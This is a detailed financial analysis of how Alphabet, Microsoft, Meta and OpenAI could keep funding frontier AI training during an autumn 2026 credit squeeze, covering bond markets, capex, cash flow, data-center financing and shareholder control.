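Investors disagreed about the cause. Portfolio managers interviewed in September said they were concerned about how much more debt the large technology companies would issue, though they did not expect the companies to default. Some funds were close to their limits on lending to a single company. Goldman Sachs expected the largest cloud companies to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from about $250 billion in 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also questioned the companies' credit quality. He pointed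 out that the cost of default insurance had risen for the big technology companies but not for banks, which issue even more debt, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. In the same article, J.P. Morgan Private Bank's Ally Betancourt said fears about credit quality may be overblown, because much of the debt comes from companies with rising earnings and little existing debt.

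The supply of new debt explains much of the premium that Alphabet and Meta paid, but not why Oracle's spread rose about twelve times as much as theirs, since Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were also borrowing enormous sums. In the autumn, investors distinguished between borrowers mainly by their ability to repay.

The higher cost may not slow the strongest companies much. John Queen, who manages bond portfolios at Capital Group, doubted that a company expecting AI to return 30% to 50% would care about an extra 50 or 100 basis points.

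### The money that kept flowing

Large sums were still available throughout the autumn. In the last week of October, when yields on some AI infrastructure debt had reached double digits, large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities warned that the technology giants could be drawn into a credit crunch because they guarantee so many other companies' projects, though it was not predicting one.

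Weaker companies could sometimes borrow from banks when they could not sell bonds on acceptable terms. The neocloud Nebius considered a high-yield bond in September but dropped the idea in October, the same month it borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup, secured on its assets. Applied Digital took out a secured bridge loan on November 20, the day after Anthropic completed its record share sale.

By late October, data center developers and neoclouds had sold $37 billion of junk bonds for American sites in 2026, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here's Why* (2026), which reposts a *Forbes* article. After such rapid growth, two months without new sales looks less alarming. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that lenders' books had filled up and that they were deciding whether they had lent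 enough for the year. If yearly limits were part of the problem, some lending could resume in January even if lenders' opinion of AI had not changed.

### How far the autumn resembled a drought

In autumn 2026, a few data center builders faced a nearly full capital freeze, but conditions for the frontier developers were milder than even an equity drought. Investors bought Anthropic's shares two weeks after technology stocks crashed, while banks were hesitating over loans for AI data centers.

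The episode gives evidence about the order in which a freeze would spread. Lenders first asked for better terms, then cut back on risky projects, and later questioned deals with strong guarantors. The episode also suggests that a developer could lose future computing capacity even if it can still raise money. Meta could still sell bonds when CleanSpark had to offer a discount to build Meta's data center. If a landlord cannot borrow at all, its tenant has to find another site, pay for construction or wait.

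None of the six developers had to go without new capital that autumn, so the episode does not show how long any of them could. Nor does it show how they would cope with a fall in revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Mills. The two-month gap was also too short to affect training much, because data centers take so long to build. Some borrowers may have waited for better terms, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from lenders' refusals.

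### Reopening in December

On December 7 Applied Digital announced plans to sell $1.49 billion of notes due in 2031. The proceeds would fund a data center building in Louisiana leased to a subsidiary of Meta and repay the November bridge loan, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026). Lenders would have first claim on nearly all the project's assets, and Applied Digital would guarantee to cover any shortfall in the money needed to finish the building on time.

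TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, was preparing a larger bond sale of about $5 billion for a site in Kentucky that Anthropic will use. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TeraWulf will add about $1 billion of its own money and that Google will guarantee the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. A month earlier, some banks had been reluctant to lend even with such guarantees.

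Analysts still expected the weaker companies to build less. On the day of Applied Digital's announcement, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud investment for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, to $754.8 billion, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg Intelligence blamed expensive credit and delays in getting power and permits.

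By December 8 neither sale had a reported final price. Applied Digital's notes will allow a fairly direct comparison with June, when the company paid 7% on notes that also mature in 2031. The tenant for the June project was CoreWeave, a much riskier company than Meta. If Applied Digital has to offer a wider spread now, even with Meta as its tenant, credit for data center builders is still tighter than it was before the autumn.

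## Google

Alphabet, Google's parent, borrowed heavily in autumn 2026 and could still do so cheaply. Its third-quarter revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.6 billion, but its capex of $51.4 billion was 121% of its operating cash flow of $42.3 billion. Free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. If Alphabet could not raise any outside capital, it would have to draw on its reserves or build more slowly. That would not necessarily hurt Gemini, since most of the capex pays for capacity that will serve later models and cloud customers.

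### New money, debt and reserves

Alphabet raised $32 billion more than it needed to cover the shortfall, before dividends, debt repayments and other investments. Rijo reports that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter and bought back no stock. Its $84.8 billion equity raise in June included $10 billion from the investment group Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

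Alphabet's long-term debt reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). The debt is still modest relative to Alphabet's income. Operating cash flow over the past twelve months was about $180 billion, so about eight months of it would repay the debt if Alphabet paused capital spending. Alphabet's cash reserves at the end of June were also larger than Anthropic's.

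### Temporary and lasting drains

Part of the third-quarter shortfall will not recur, because it came from a $5.2 billion European Union fine that Alphabet paid over its Android phone software (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet also recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two newer European fines, which it appealed in October, so it may pay more in fines later, though probably not on the same scale.

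Another $3.2 billion went into inventory. Google has begun to sell its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), as complete systems that customers install in their own data centers, and it has to buy the components before the customers pay. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that signed contracts cover all of this inventory, according to a Chinese transcript of the earnings call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), so Google should get the cash back when it delivers the systems. But as long as the business grows, Google will have to buy more components for each round of deliveries than for the last. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and management expects much larger system sales in 2027. In a drought, Google could stop accepting new orders and collect payment on existing ones.

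Capital expenditure is the lasting drain on Alphabet's cash. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said that about 65% of the quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last seven to forty years. Alphabet kept its 2026 plan at $195–205 billion. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that it should spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. Ashkenazi also told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027, when Wheatley puts spending at more than $300 billion.

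### How far building would have to slow

Alphabet would have had to cut its third-quarter capex by $9.1 billion, or about 18%, to need no outside money that quarter. It would still have spent $42 billion, slightly less than in the second quarter and 77% more than a year earlier.

The size of the cut depends heavily on the starting quarter. In the table, the fourth-quarter row assumes that operating cash flow stays at its third-quarter level, excluding the fine, and the 2027 row assumes no growth from the past twelve months.

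| Case | Operating cash flow | Capex | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, as reported | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | 18% |
| Third quarter without the fine | $47.5bn | $51.4bn | 8% |
| Third quarter without the fine or the added inventory | $50.7bn | $51.4bn | 1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026, as planned | $47.5bn | $63–73bn | 25–35% |
| 2027, at $300 billion | $180bn | $300bn | 40% |

Excluding the fine and the added inventory, Alphabet almost covered its third-quarter spending without outside money. By 2027 it will depend on investors and lenders for a large part of its building plan unless its income rises very quickly. Operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. Even if it grew at that rate again, Alphabet would still have to cut its 2027 building plan by about a third if it couldn't raise money. The $32 billion left over from the third quarter's fundraising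 would cover the shortfall for roughly four to six months at the fourth quarter's planned pace. These figures exclude dividends and maturing debt.

Alphabet's contracts may also stop it from cutting so much. Rijo reports that it has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and another $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not started. If the purchases fell due evenly until the end of 2031, they would cost about $176 billion a year, nearly all of Alphabet's current operating cash flow. That comparison overstates the burden in some ways, because electricity and video rights are already deducted from operating cash flow, customers will pay for some of the chips, and some of the payments come after 2031. But more of the payments may fall in the early years. An 18% cut looks manageable, but to cut 40% Alphabet might need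 its suppliers to accept delays.

### What this would mean for Gemini

Google doesn't publish what it spends on training Gemini, so any comparison has to use estimates for the industry. A frontier training run that finishes in December 2026 probably costs between $1.7 billion and $3 billion. Alphabet's operations generate $3 billion in about a week.

Judging by Anthropic's bills, all the development compute at a leading lab costs perhaps $24 billion to $29 billion a year, which would be 13–16% of Google's operating cash flow over the past year. An estimate based on Alphabet's accounts is somewhat lower. Depreciation on its property and equipment was $8.4 billion in the third quarter. If Google's AI laboratory uses half of the company's computing power, which is Epoch AI's first guess, its share would be about $4.2 billion a quarter, or $17 billion a year before electricity and staff. Some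 of that depreciation is on offices and other buildings, so the true figure may be lower. Google probably pays less than Anthropic for the same amount of computing because it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

Cancelling Gemini would do little to close Alphabet's funding gap, because Google has already paid for the chips it trains on. Postponing data centers would save far more cash.

That would leave less capacity for later Gemini models, but the shortage might be mild. At the $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, $180 billion a year would still build about four gigawatts. Google's future models would grow more slowly than planned, but a rival that could build nothing would fall much further behind.

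### Owning the chips, the data centers and the lab

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google trains its models in data centers it owns, on chips it designed. No cloud supplier can cut off that capacity, and running it takes little cash. Alphabet's management sets the budget of Google's research lab, which has no separate bank balance to run down.

Google still depends on suppliers to expand. It buys components for its chips, and it doesn't have enough computing power for its current business. Management said on the October call that Google would use more capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter, which would somewhat reduce Google Cloud's profit margin. An investment drought could hurt those companies and delay their deliveries.

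The shortage also means that Google has to divide its chips between Gemini and its cloud customers. Google Cloud has a backlog of $561 billion in contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Management expects to earn slightly more than 55% of it within two years, or roughly $155 billion a year, compared with an annualized $123 billion in the third quarter. Some of it will come from software and from TPU systems in customers' own buildings, but much of the rest needs capacity that Google does not yet have. If a freeze stopped construction, Google might have to either delay what it owes its customers or take chips away from its lab.

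Shareholders would have a reason to prefer that Google rent its chips to cloud customers rather than use them for training. Google Cloud's operating profit was 36% of its revenue in the third quarter, after depreciation. Google has already paid for the installed chips, so the cash it keeps from renting them out is more than 36% of revenue.

Selling TPU systems adds to this competition. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and has agreed to offer systems through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI. A system in a customer's data center earns money early, but Google cannot later use it to train Gemini. Google has more control over its computing than any lab that rents, but it may not always put training first.

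### Whether Google is the safest of the six

Google is less safe than Microsoft on free cash flow alone. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, while Microsoft's was still positive, so Microsoft could have kept building at the same pace without new capital. Google's position is stronger when it comes to funding training. It has a frontier model, the chips to train the next one, and enough income to run those chips as long as its older businesses hold up. If outside investment stopped completely but Google's revenue stayed steady, it would be hard to find a financial reason for Google to stop training.

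Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after it published its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates made during the day put the loss of market value at $480 billion to $511 billion. Revenue and earnings had both missed analysts' forecasts for the first time in almost four years. Much of the earnings miss came from a non-cash loss of $8.7 billion on Alphabet's investments. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, was more worried that operating profit had also fallen short, and argued that AI spending had started to reduce profits as well as cash flow and that rising depreciation would make this worse.

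The fall didn't reduce Alphabet's cash, but after a 12.64% drop, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same sum. Alphabet can bear this easily because it was still worth more than $3 trillion, so it could raise $30 billion by increasing its number of shares by less than 1%.

A less obvious weakness is that Alphabet pays employees partly in stock, which cost it $8.6 billion in the third quarter. If its shares fell so far that employees insisted on cash for the full amount, Alphabet would need to cut that quarter's capex by about 34% rather than 18%.

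A fall in advertising revenue would be more serious than a lower share price. Search brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, and its growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. In the third quarter, clicks on Google's ads rose 8% and the average price per click rose 4%. The price also rose 4% over the first nine months, so the slowdown came from clicks. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. But more of them now go through AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, which earns less from advertising. Google may find ways to put more ads there, as it says it is doing, but otherwise its AI products will weaken the search business that funds them.

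If a recession also cut Search revenue by 10% from its third-quarter level of $63.4 billion, and Alphabet's costs stayed the same, operating cash flow would drop to $36 billion and the cut needed in capex would rise to 30%. If revenue fell 20%, the cut would be 42%. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because taxes and Google's payments to partners for sending it traffic would fall too. Even with costs unchanged, Search would have to lose two-thirds of its revenue before operating cash flow reached zero. A recession could therefore stop much of Google's construction, but it would have to be extraordinarily deep to make running the existing chips unaffordable.

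Google Cloud makes Alphabet less dependent on advertising. It accounted for about 60% of the company's revenue growth over the year and 80% of its operating profit growth. Some of Cloud's revenue comes from AI labs, which might lose funding in a drought. Kurian named the labs among the main sources of demand for TPUs, along with financial firms and other large businesses, but Google gives no figure for their share.

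According to its accounts, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, which would be about 22% of Google Cloud's backlog if Google counts all of it there. Anthropic's current payments are probably a smaller share of Cloud's revenue, roughly 11% if a third of its third-quarter computing bill of almost $10 billion went to Google. Google may also receive more of Anthropic's spending indirectly, through companies that buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic.

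If AI labs made up a fifth of Cloud's revenue and stopped paying, Alphabet would lose about $6 billion in revenue a quarter, roughly as much as from a 10% fall in Search. It would get back the chips those labs had been renting in its own data centers and could use them for Gemini or rent them to other customers. Its stake in Anthropic would probably also lose value. And it might have to pay on its $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, including sites that Anthropic leases.

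## Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's operations generated enough cash to cover its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's fell slightly short. Either company could afford to train frontier models through a long drought if it slowed its construction. It is harder to predict whether both would, because Microsoft can buy models from other developers, and at Meta one shareholder can make the decision alone.

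### Cash flow in the third quarter

The two companies' cash flows have moved in the same direction, but Microsoft started with far more to spare.

| July–September 2026 | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92.3bn | $64.6bn |
| Operating cash flow | $58.0bn | $32.8bn |
| Capex paid in cash | $39.4bn | $34.9bn |
| Free cash flow | $18.6bn | −$2.1bn |
| Free cash flow a year earlier | $25.7bn | $10.6bn |

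Microsoft's free cash flow doesn't count all of its capital spending, which was $45.2 billion including finance leases, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. About $5.8 billion of that will come out of Microsoft's cash in later quarters, because a finance lease lets a company use an asset for most of its life and pay in installments. Microsoft had planned to spend roughly $50 billion, but outside companies delivered some computing capacity late. If it had spent the other $4.8 billion in cash, its free cash flow would still have been almost $14 billion.

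That margin is likely to shrink. Microsoft's management expects capital spending of more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. At the end of June, the company also had $329.1 billion of data center leases that had not yet started, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). That equals more than five quarters of operating cash flow at the latest rate, though rent on such leases is normally paid over many years.

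Microsoft could save some cash without cutting spending on its data centers. It spent $4.4 billion buying back its own shares during the quarter, and it could stop those purchases at any time. On October 29 it also sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

Meta has less room, although its cash shortfall was only 6% of its capex. The $9.9 billion it set aside to settle lawsuits by American states over social media and teenagers' mental health probably explains little of that shortfall, though it cut operating profit from $22.9 billion to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Most of the cash will therefore leave in later years, whereas Alphabet paid its European fine within the quarter.

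Meta may soon owe $25 billion more. Hours before it published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay that amount in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, it will owe about as much as a leading lab spends on development compute in a year.

The fourth quarter will strain Meta's cash more than the third did. Meta had spent $85.8 billion on capex by the end of September and plans $135–145 billion for the year, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, Meta's operations generated $96.9 billion in cash in the first nine months. That was 53% of revenue, and at the same rate, the $73–76 billion of revenue that Meta forecasts for the fourth quarter would bring in $39–41 billion. Meta would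 be $9–20 billion short, and without outside money it would have to cut the quarter's capex by roughly 18–34%. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, expects Meta to start raising money as soon as this fall.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft came out with about 27% of the company, though later share sales to other investors have probably reduced that stake. Under an agreement signed at the time, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft kept a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use its models until 2032, and became free to develop the most advanced AI on its own. The companies' relationship has since become less exclusive, though they still have close financial ties, according to 24matins'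 *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

OpenAI is now one of Microsoft's largest sources of income. It brought in $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. This was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses for PCs and Surface devices (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). The $10 billion includes OpenAI's payments for computing and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. The total for the fiscal year that ended in June was $24.1 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an analysis that Corden (2026) describes in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

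OpenAI also accounts for a large part of Microsoft's expected revenue. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release reports a backlog of $677 billion in contracts with business customers, up from $392 billion a year earlier. Zacks noted that the earlier figure did not include OpenAI's new $250 billion commitment, which equals almost nine-tenths of the increase.

In January 2026 Microsoft said OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion. If OpenAI has signed no new contracts since, it accounts for between 36% and 42% of the current backlog, depending on how much of its spending has counted against those contracts. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft of $44.9 billion could account for nearly another 7%. Microsoft would still have more than $350 billion of contracts with other customers, close to a year of its total revenue.

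OpenAI loses billions of dollars a year, and its contract with Microsoft is worth only what OpenAI can pay. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills, up from $6 billion in June and equal to about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. A customer that buys more each quarter will normally owe more, so the increase is not a sign of distress, but late payment would show up in this figure first.

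If OpenAI had paid nothing in the third quarter and Microsoft's costs had stayed the same, Microsoft's free cash flow would have dropped from $18.6 billion to $8.6 billion. Free cash flow would be close to zero in the next quarter, with more than $50 billion of capital spending. Microsoft could then build less, since much of its expansion is for OpenAI. A collapse in the value of its stake in OpenAI would reduce Microsoft's reported profit but not its cash.

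### Whether Microsoft would train without OpenAI

The funding condition takes D, the yearly cost of the optional training plan, as given. **Ability to pay** is the largest D a company could fund through a drought, and **willingness to pay** is the D it would choose. The two are usually close at a lab that sells only AI, because it has no other business to rely on, but they could be far apart at Microsoft.

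Microsoft can clearly afford to keep funding training runs. A leading lab's development compute costs perhaps $24–29 billion a year, which is 10–13% of Microsoft's operating cash flow at the latest quarterly rate and less than half of its free cash flow.

So far, however, Microsoft has put much less into its own models than the leading labs have into theirs. It trained MAI-1-preview, a language model released in August 2025, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly three to seven times as many for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Microsoft may have trained far larger models since.

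Microsoft does not publish what it spends on training runs, and its capex figures give little indication. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that about half of one quarter's capex went to processors and other equipment for Azure customers, Microsoft's own AI products, and research by its product teams. Microsoft did not break that sum down among the three.

If OpenAI faltered, Microsoft would have the chips to replace it. OpenAI pays Microsoft at a rate of $40 billion a year. Part of that is a revenue share, but the rest buys computing capacity, which might be enough for a frontier lab's entire development program if OpenAI gave it up.

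Microsoft could immediately rent those chips to other customers as long as demand stayed strong. In October, demand was strong enough for Microsoft to forecast Azure growth of 49–50% for the following quarter. In a freeze with falling revenue, some of the chips might stand idle, so training would cost Microsoft the least when its investors were most nervous about AI.

Microsoft might still decide that it does not need its own frontier model. Chief executive Satya Nadella told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft would create value by building systems of AI agents and linking them together, according to Constellation Research. A company with that strategy can buy models from other developers. Microsoft could offer its customers Anthropic's models and, for a time, keep using the last models OpenAI had finished.

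Buying looks less attractive if the drought is severe. A drought that caused OpenAI to fail could also weaken Anthropic, and Google might then be the only strong supplier left. Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, office software and search, so Microsoft would depend on a rival for one of its most important components. OpenAI's finished models would also fall behind within a year or two.

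Microsoft's behavior in November 2023 suggests that it would try to keep OpenAI's research going. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft offered within days to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned to OpenAI instead. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft could make a similar offer, and it already has a license to OpenAI's models and much of the computing power. Microsoft would probably keep training frontier models if it could hire the people who know how to train them. If those people went elsewhere, it would be cheaper to buy models and train smaller ones, and Microsoft would have much less reason to run a frontier program.

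### Meta's chips and its advertisers

Meta has already decided to compete at the frontier. Meta (2026) describes Muse Wonder, released in October, as its first frontier model. If Meta's operating cash flow continued at the rate of the first nine months, a program as large as a leading lab's would take 19–22% of it, about twice the share at Microsoft.

Microsoft and Google can offset the cost of their chips by renting them to cloud customers, but Meta has no comparable cloud business. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). As 王 points out, Meta earns its return on AI mainly by making its advertising more effective.

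Meta does earn a return on AI through advertising. It showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, and the AI systems that choose which posts and ads people see probably contributed to this growth. But Meta could keep improving those systems without training a successor to Muse Wonder. Advertising income is therefore weak evidence that frontier training pays for itself, and a chief executive who had to justify each project by its revenue might cut the frontier models first.

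Selling ads also gives Meta less certainty about future income. A cloud customer may sign a contract for several years, which a lender can examine before financing the chips, whereas most advertisers can cut their budgets at short notice. If the drought came with a recession, Meta would not have signed contracts on the scale of Microsoft's $677 billion to support its income, although some of those contracts might fail.

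If advertising revenue had been 10% lower in the third quarter and Meta's costs had stayed the same, operating cash flow would have been $26.5 billion, and Meta would have had to cut capex by 24% to do without outside money. With advertising revenue down 20%, the cut would have been 42%. Advertising revenue would have had to fall by about half before Meta's operations stopped generating cash. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because taxes would have fallen as well.

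Muse also adds to Meta's costs. Fitzgerald quotes Meta telling investors in October that Muse is very compute-intensive to run and should become profitable only after its revenue grows and Meta makes it more than ten times as cost-efficient. Meta expects to reach that efficiency within a year. Until then, each new user costs Meta money, and in a drought it might have to limit Muse usage to keep chips for training.

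Meta could cut Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, which it forecasts will lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The company has already begun to move investment from the division to AI. Closing Reality Labs would free less than $15 billion in cash, since part of the loss is depreciation and stock pay, but the savings could cover a large part of a frontier lab's yearly computing bill.

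### Data centers that others borrow for

Meta reduces its upfront costs by placing some data centers in separate companies. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta's share is $8.2 billion, and outside investors and lenders supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

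Meta announced the terms for its Louisiana campus in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company that holds the site, and bond buyers lent most of the money. Meta manages the construction and will lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. Under a **residual value guarantee**, if Meta leaves during the first sixteen years of operation, it may have to compensate the other investors for a fall in the campus's value, up to a fixed limit.

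A hypothetical $10 billion campus illustrates who would lose money. Meta puts in $2 billion, a fund puts in $1 billion, and lenders supply $7 billion. Meta guarantees that the campus will be worth at least $8 billion when Meta leaves. Meta leaves after four years, and the campus sells for $5 billion. For simplicity, the lenders have by then received interest but none of their $7 billion back.

| What happens | Meta loses | The fund loses | Lenders lose |
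|---|---|---|---|
| Meta pays the full $3bn guarantee | $5bn | $0 | $0 |
| The guarantee has a limit of $2bn | $4bn | $1bn | $0 |
| Meta cannot pay | $2bn | $1bn | $2bn |

If the site loses value because demand for AI falls, Meta bears most of the loss, even though others did most of the borrowing. The lenders lose money only if the loss is much larger than the guarantee covers or if Meta itself is in serious trouble, which is why they will lend against a building with a four-year lease.

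In an investment drought, a financing vehicle that had already raised its money could finish building, and Meta would then have to start paying rent even if the drought continued. Without new vehicles, Meta would have to build with its own cash or wait. It might also have to wait at sites where it is only a tenant, such as CleanSpark's.

### Zuckerberg's votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company but controls 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that most investors hold carry one. Even if every other shareholder wanted Meta to stop training frontier models, they could not outvote him or replace the directors who approve his budget.

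In October 2026 he used those votes to approve a new class of shares, Class C, which have no vote. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to its shareholders, reports that holding companies with 56.1% of the votes consented in writing, so Meta did not need to hold a shareholder vote. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the plan. In January 2027 shareholders will receive one Class C share for every share they own. Meta can then sell more Class C shares to raise money, or use them to pay staff and buy companies, without reducing Zuckerberg's control.

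Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026), so keeping him in control was not yet a real limit on its fundraising. The new Class C shares may matter more for his own finances, since he could sell them to pay a proposed California wealth tax that could cost him about $12 billion.

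If Zuckerberg sold all of his non-voting shares, he would own about 6.5% of Meta and still have 61% of the votes. If an expensive training program failed, he would bear half as much of the loss as he would now. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, as Dina (2026) reports in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. If its investors came to see frontier training as a waste of money, they could vote against directors who supported it, and management would probably change course long before such a vote. For now, investors may tolerate heavy spending at Microsoft or Meta. JPMorgan's Mark Schilsky, whom Ehsan quotes, thinks they care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. They could become less tolerant later, as depreciation on the chips and buildings added in 2026 reduces earnings.

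Zuckerberg's voting control lets him pursue Meta's training plans over the objections of existing shareholders, but he cannot make anyone buy new shares or bonds. Unhappy shareholders can also sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for Meta to pay its researchers in stock. Zuckerberg sometimes responds to such pressure. In 2022 and 2023, after Meta's shares had lost about three-quarters of their value, he cut some 21,000 jobs and scaled back planned capex.

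In a full capital freeze, Mark Zuckerberg would be more likely than Microsoft's management to protect frontier training, because he has staked Meta's strategy on it and can overrule investors who disagree. But Meta's operations generate only a little more than half as much cash as Microsoft's. To keep training funded, he would have to cut spending on construction, Reality Labs or the free use of Muse.

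## OpenAI

OpenAI has no older business whose profits could support its research, and it relies on outside money more than any other frontier developer. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $35 billion. If investors and lenders stopped funding it at the start of 2027, OpenAI could probably keep to its plans for between ten months and a little over two and a half years. The range is wide because its revenue is hard to predict, and because the best figure for its reserves may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

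### Revenue and two figures for the loss

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Bloomberg attributed the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Businesses now supply more than half of the revenue.

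OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter is reported as either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The lower figure is an adjusted loss that excludes the shares OpenAI gives employees as pay. Those shares cost $2.6 billion, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The adjusted loss is more useful for judging how OpenAI would fare in a drought, though the company would need about $10 billion more a year if it had to replace all the stock pay with cash.

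OpenAI's loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Its total loss still grew by $0.8 billion, because costs excluding stock compensation rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

Research accounts for most of OpenAI's losses. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives details of the company's audited accounts for 2025. They show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and research and development costs of $19.2 billion, more than half of which went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Without research and development, OpenAI would have lost less than $2 billion. It could therefore have nearly covered its costs by not developing new models, but it would soon have stopped being a frontier developer.

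### Why the burn rose so quickly

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). In February it had forecast a burn of $25 billion for the year. By December the forecast had risen to $45 billion, which The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes to spending that accelerated sharply in the second half.

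To reach $45 billion, OpenAI would have to burn $41.3 billion in the last three quarters of 2026. That is about $14 billion a quarter if the burn was even, or almost $19 billion in each of the last two quarters if the second resembled the first. A reasonable guess at OpenAI's burn rate at the end of 2026 is between the two, at $16 billion a quarter, or roughly $65 billion a year.

OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It would have to cut its burn by more than a third from the late-2026 rate. The company expects to do this by tripling revenue from $35 billion to $105 billion.

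OpenAI's cash burn is also larger than its adjusted losses. If it loses about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its adjusted losses for the last three quarters will total $32 billion, $9 billion less than its cash burn. Deposits and advance payments for computing capacity could explain much of the gap.

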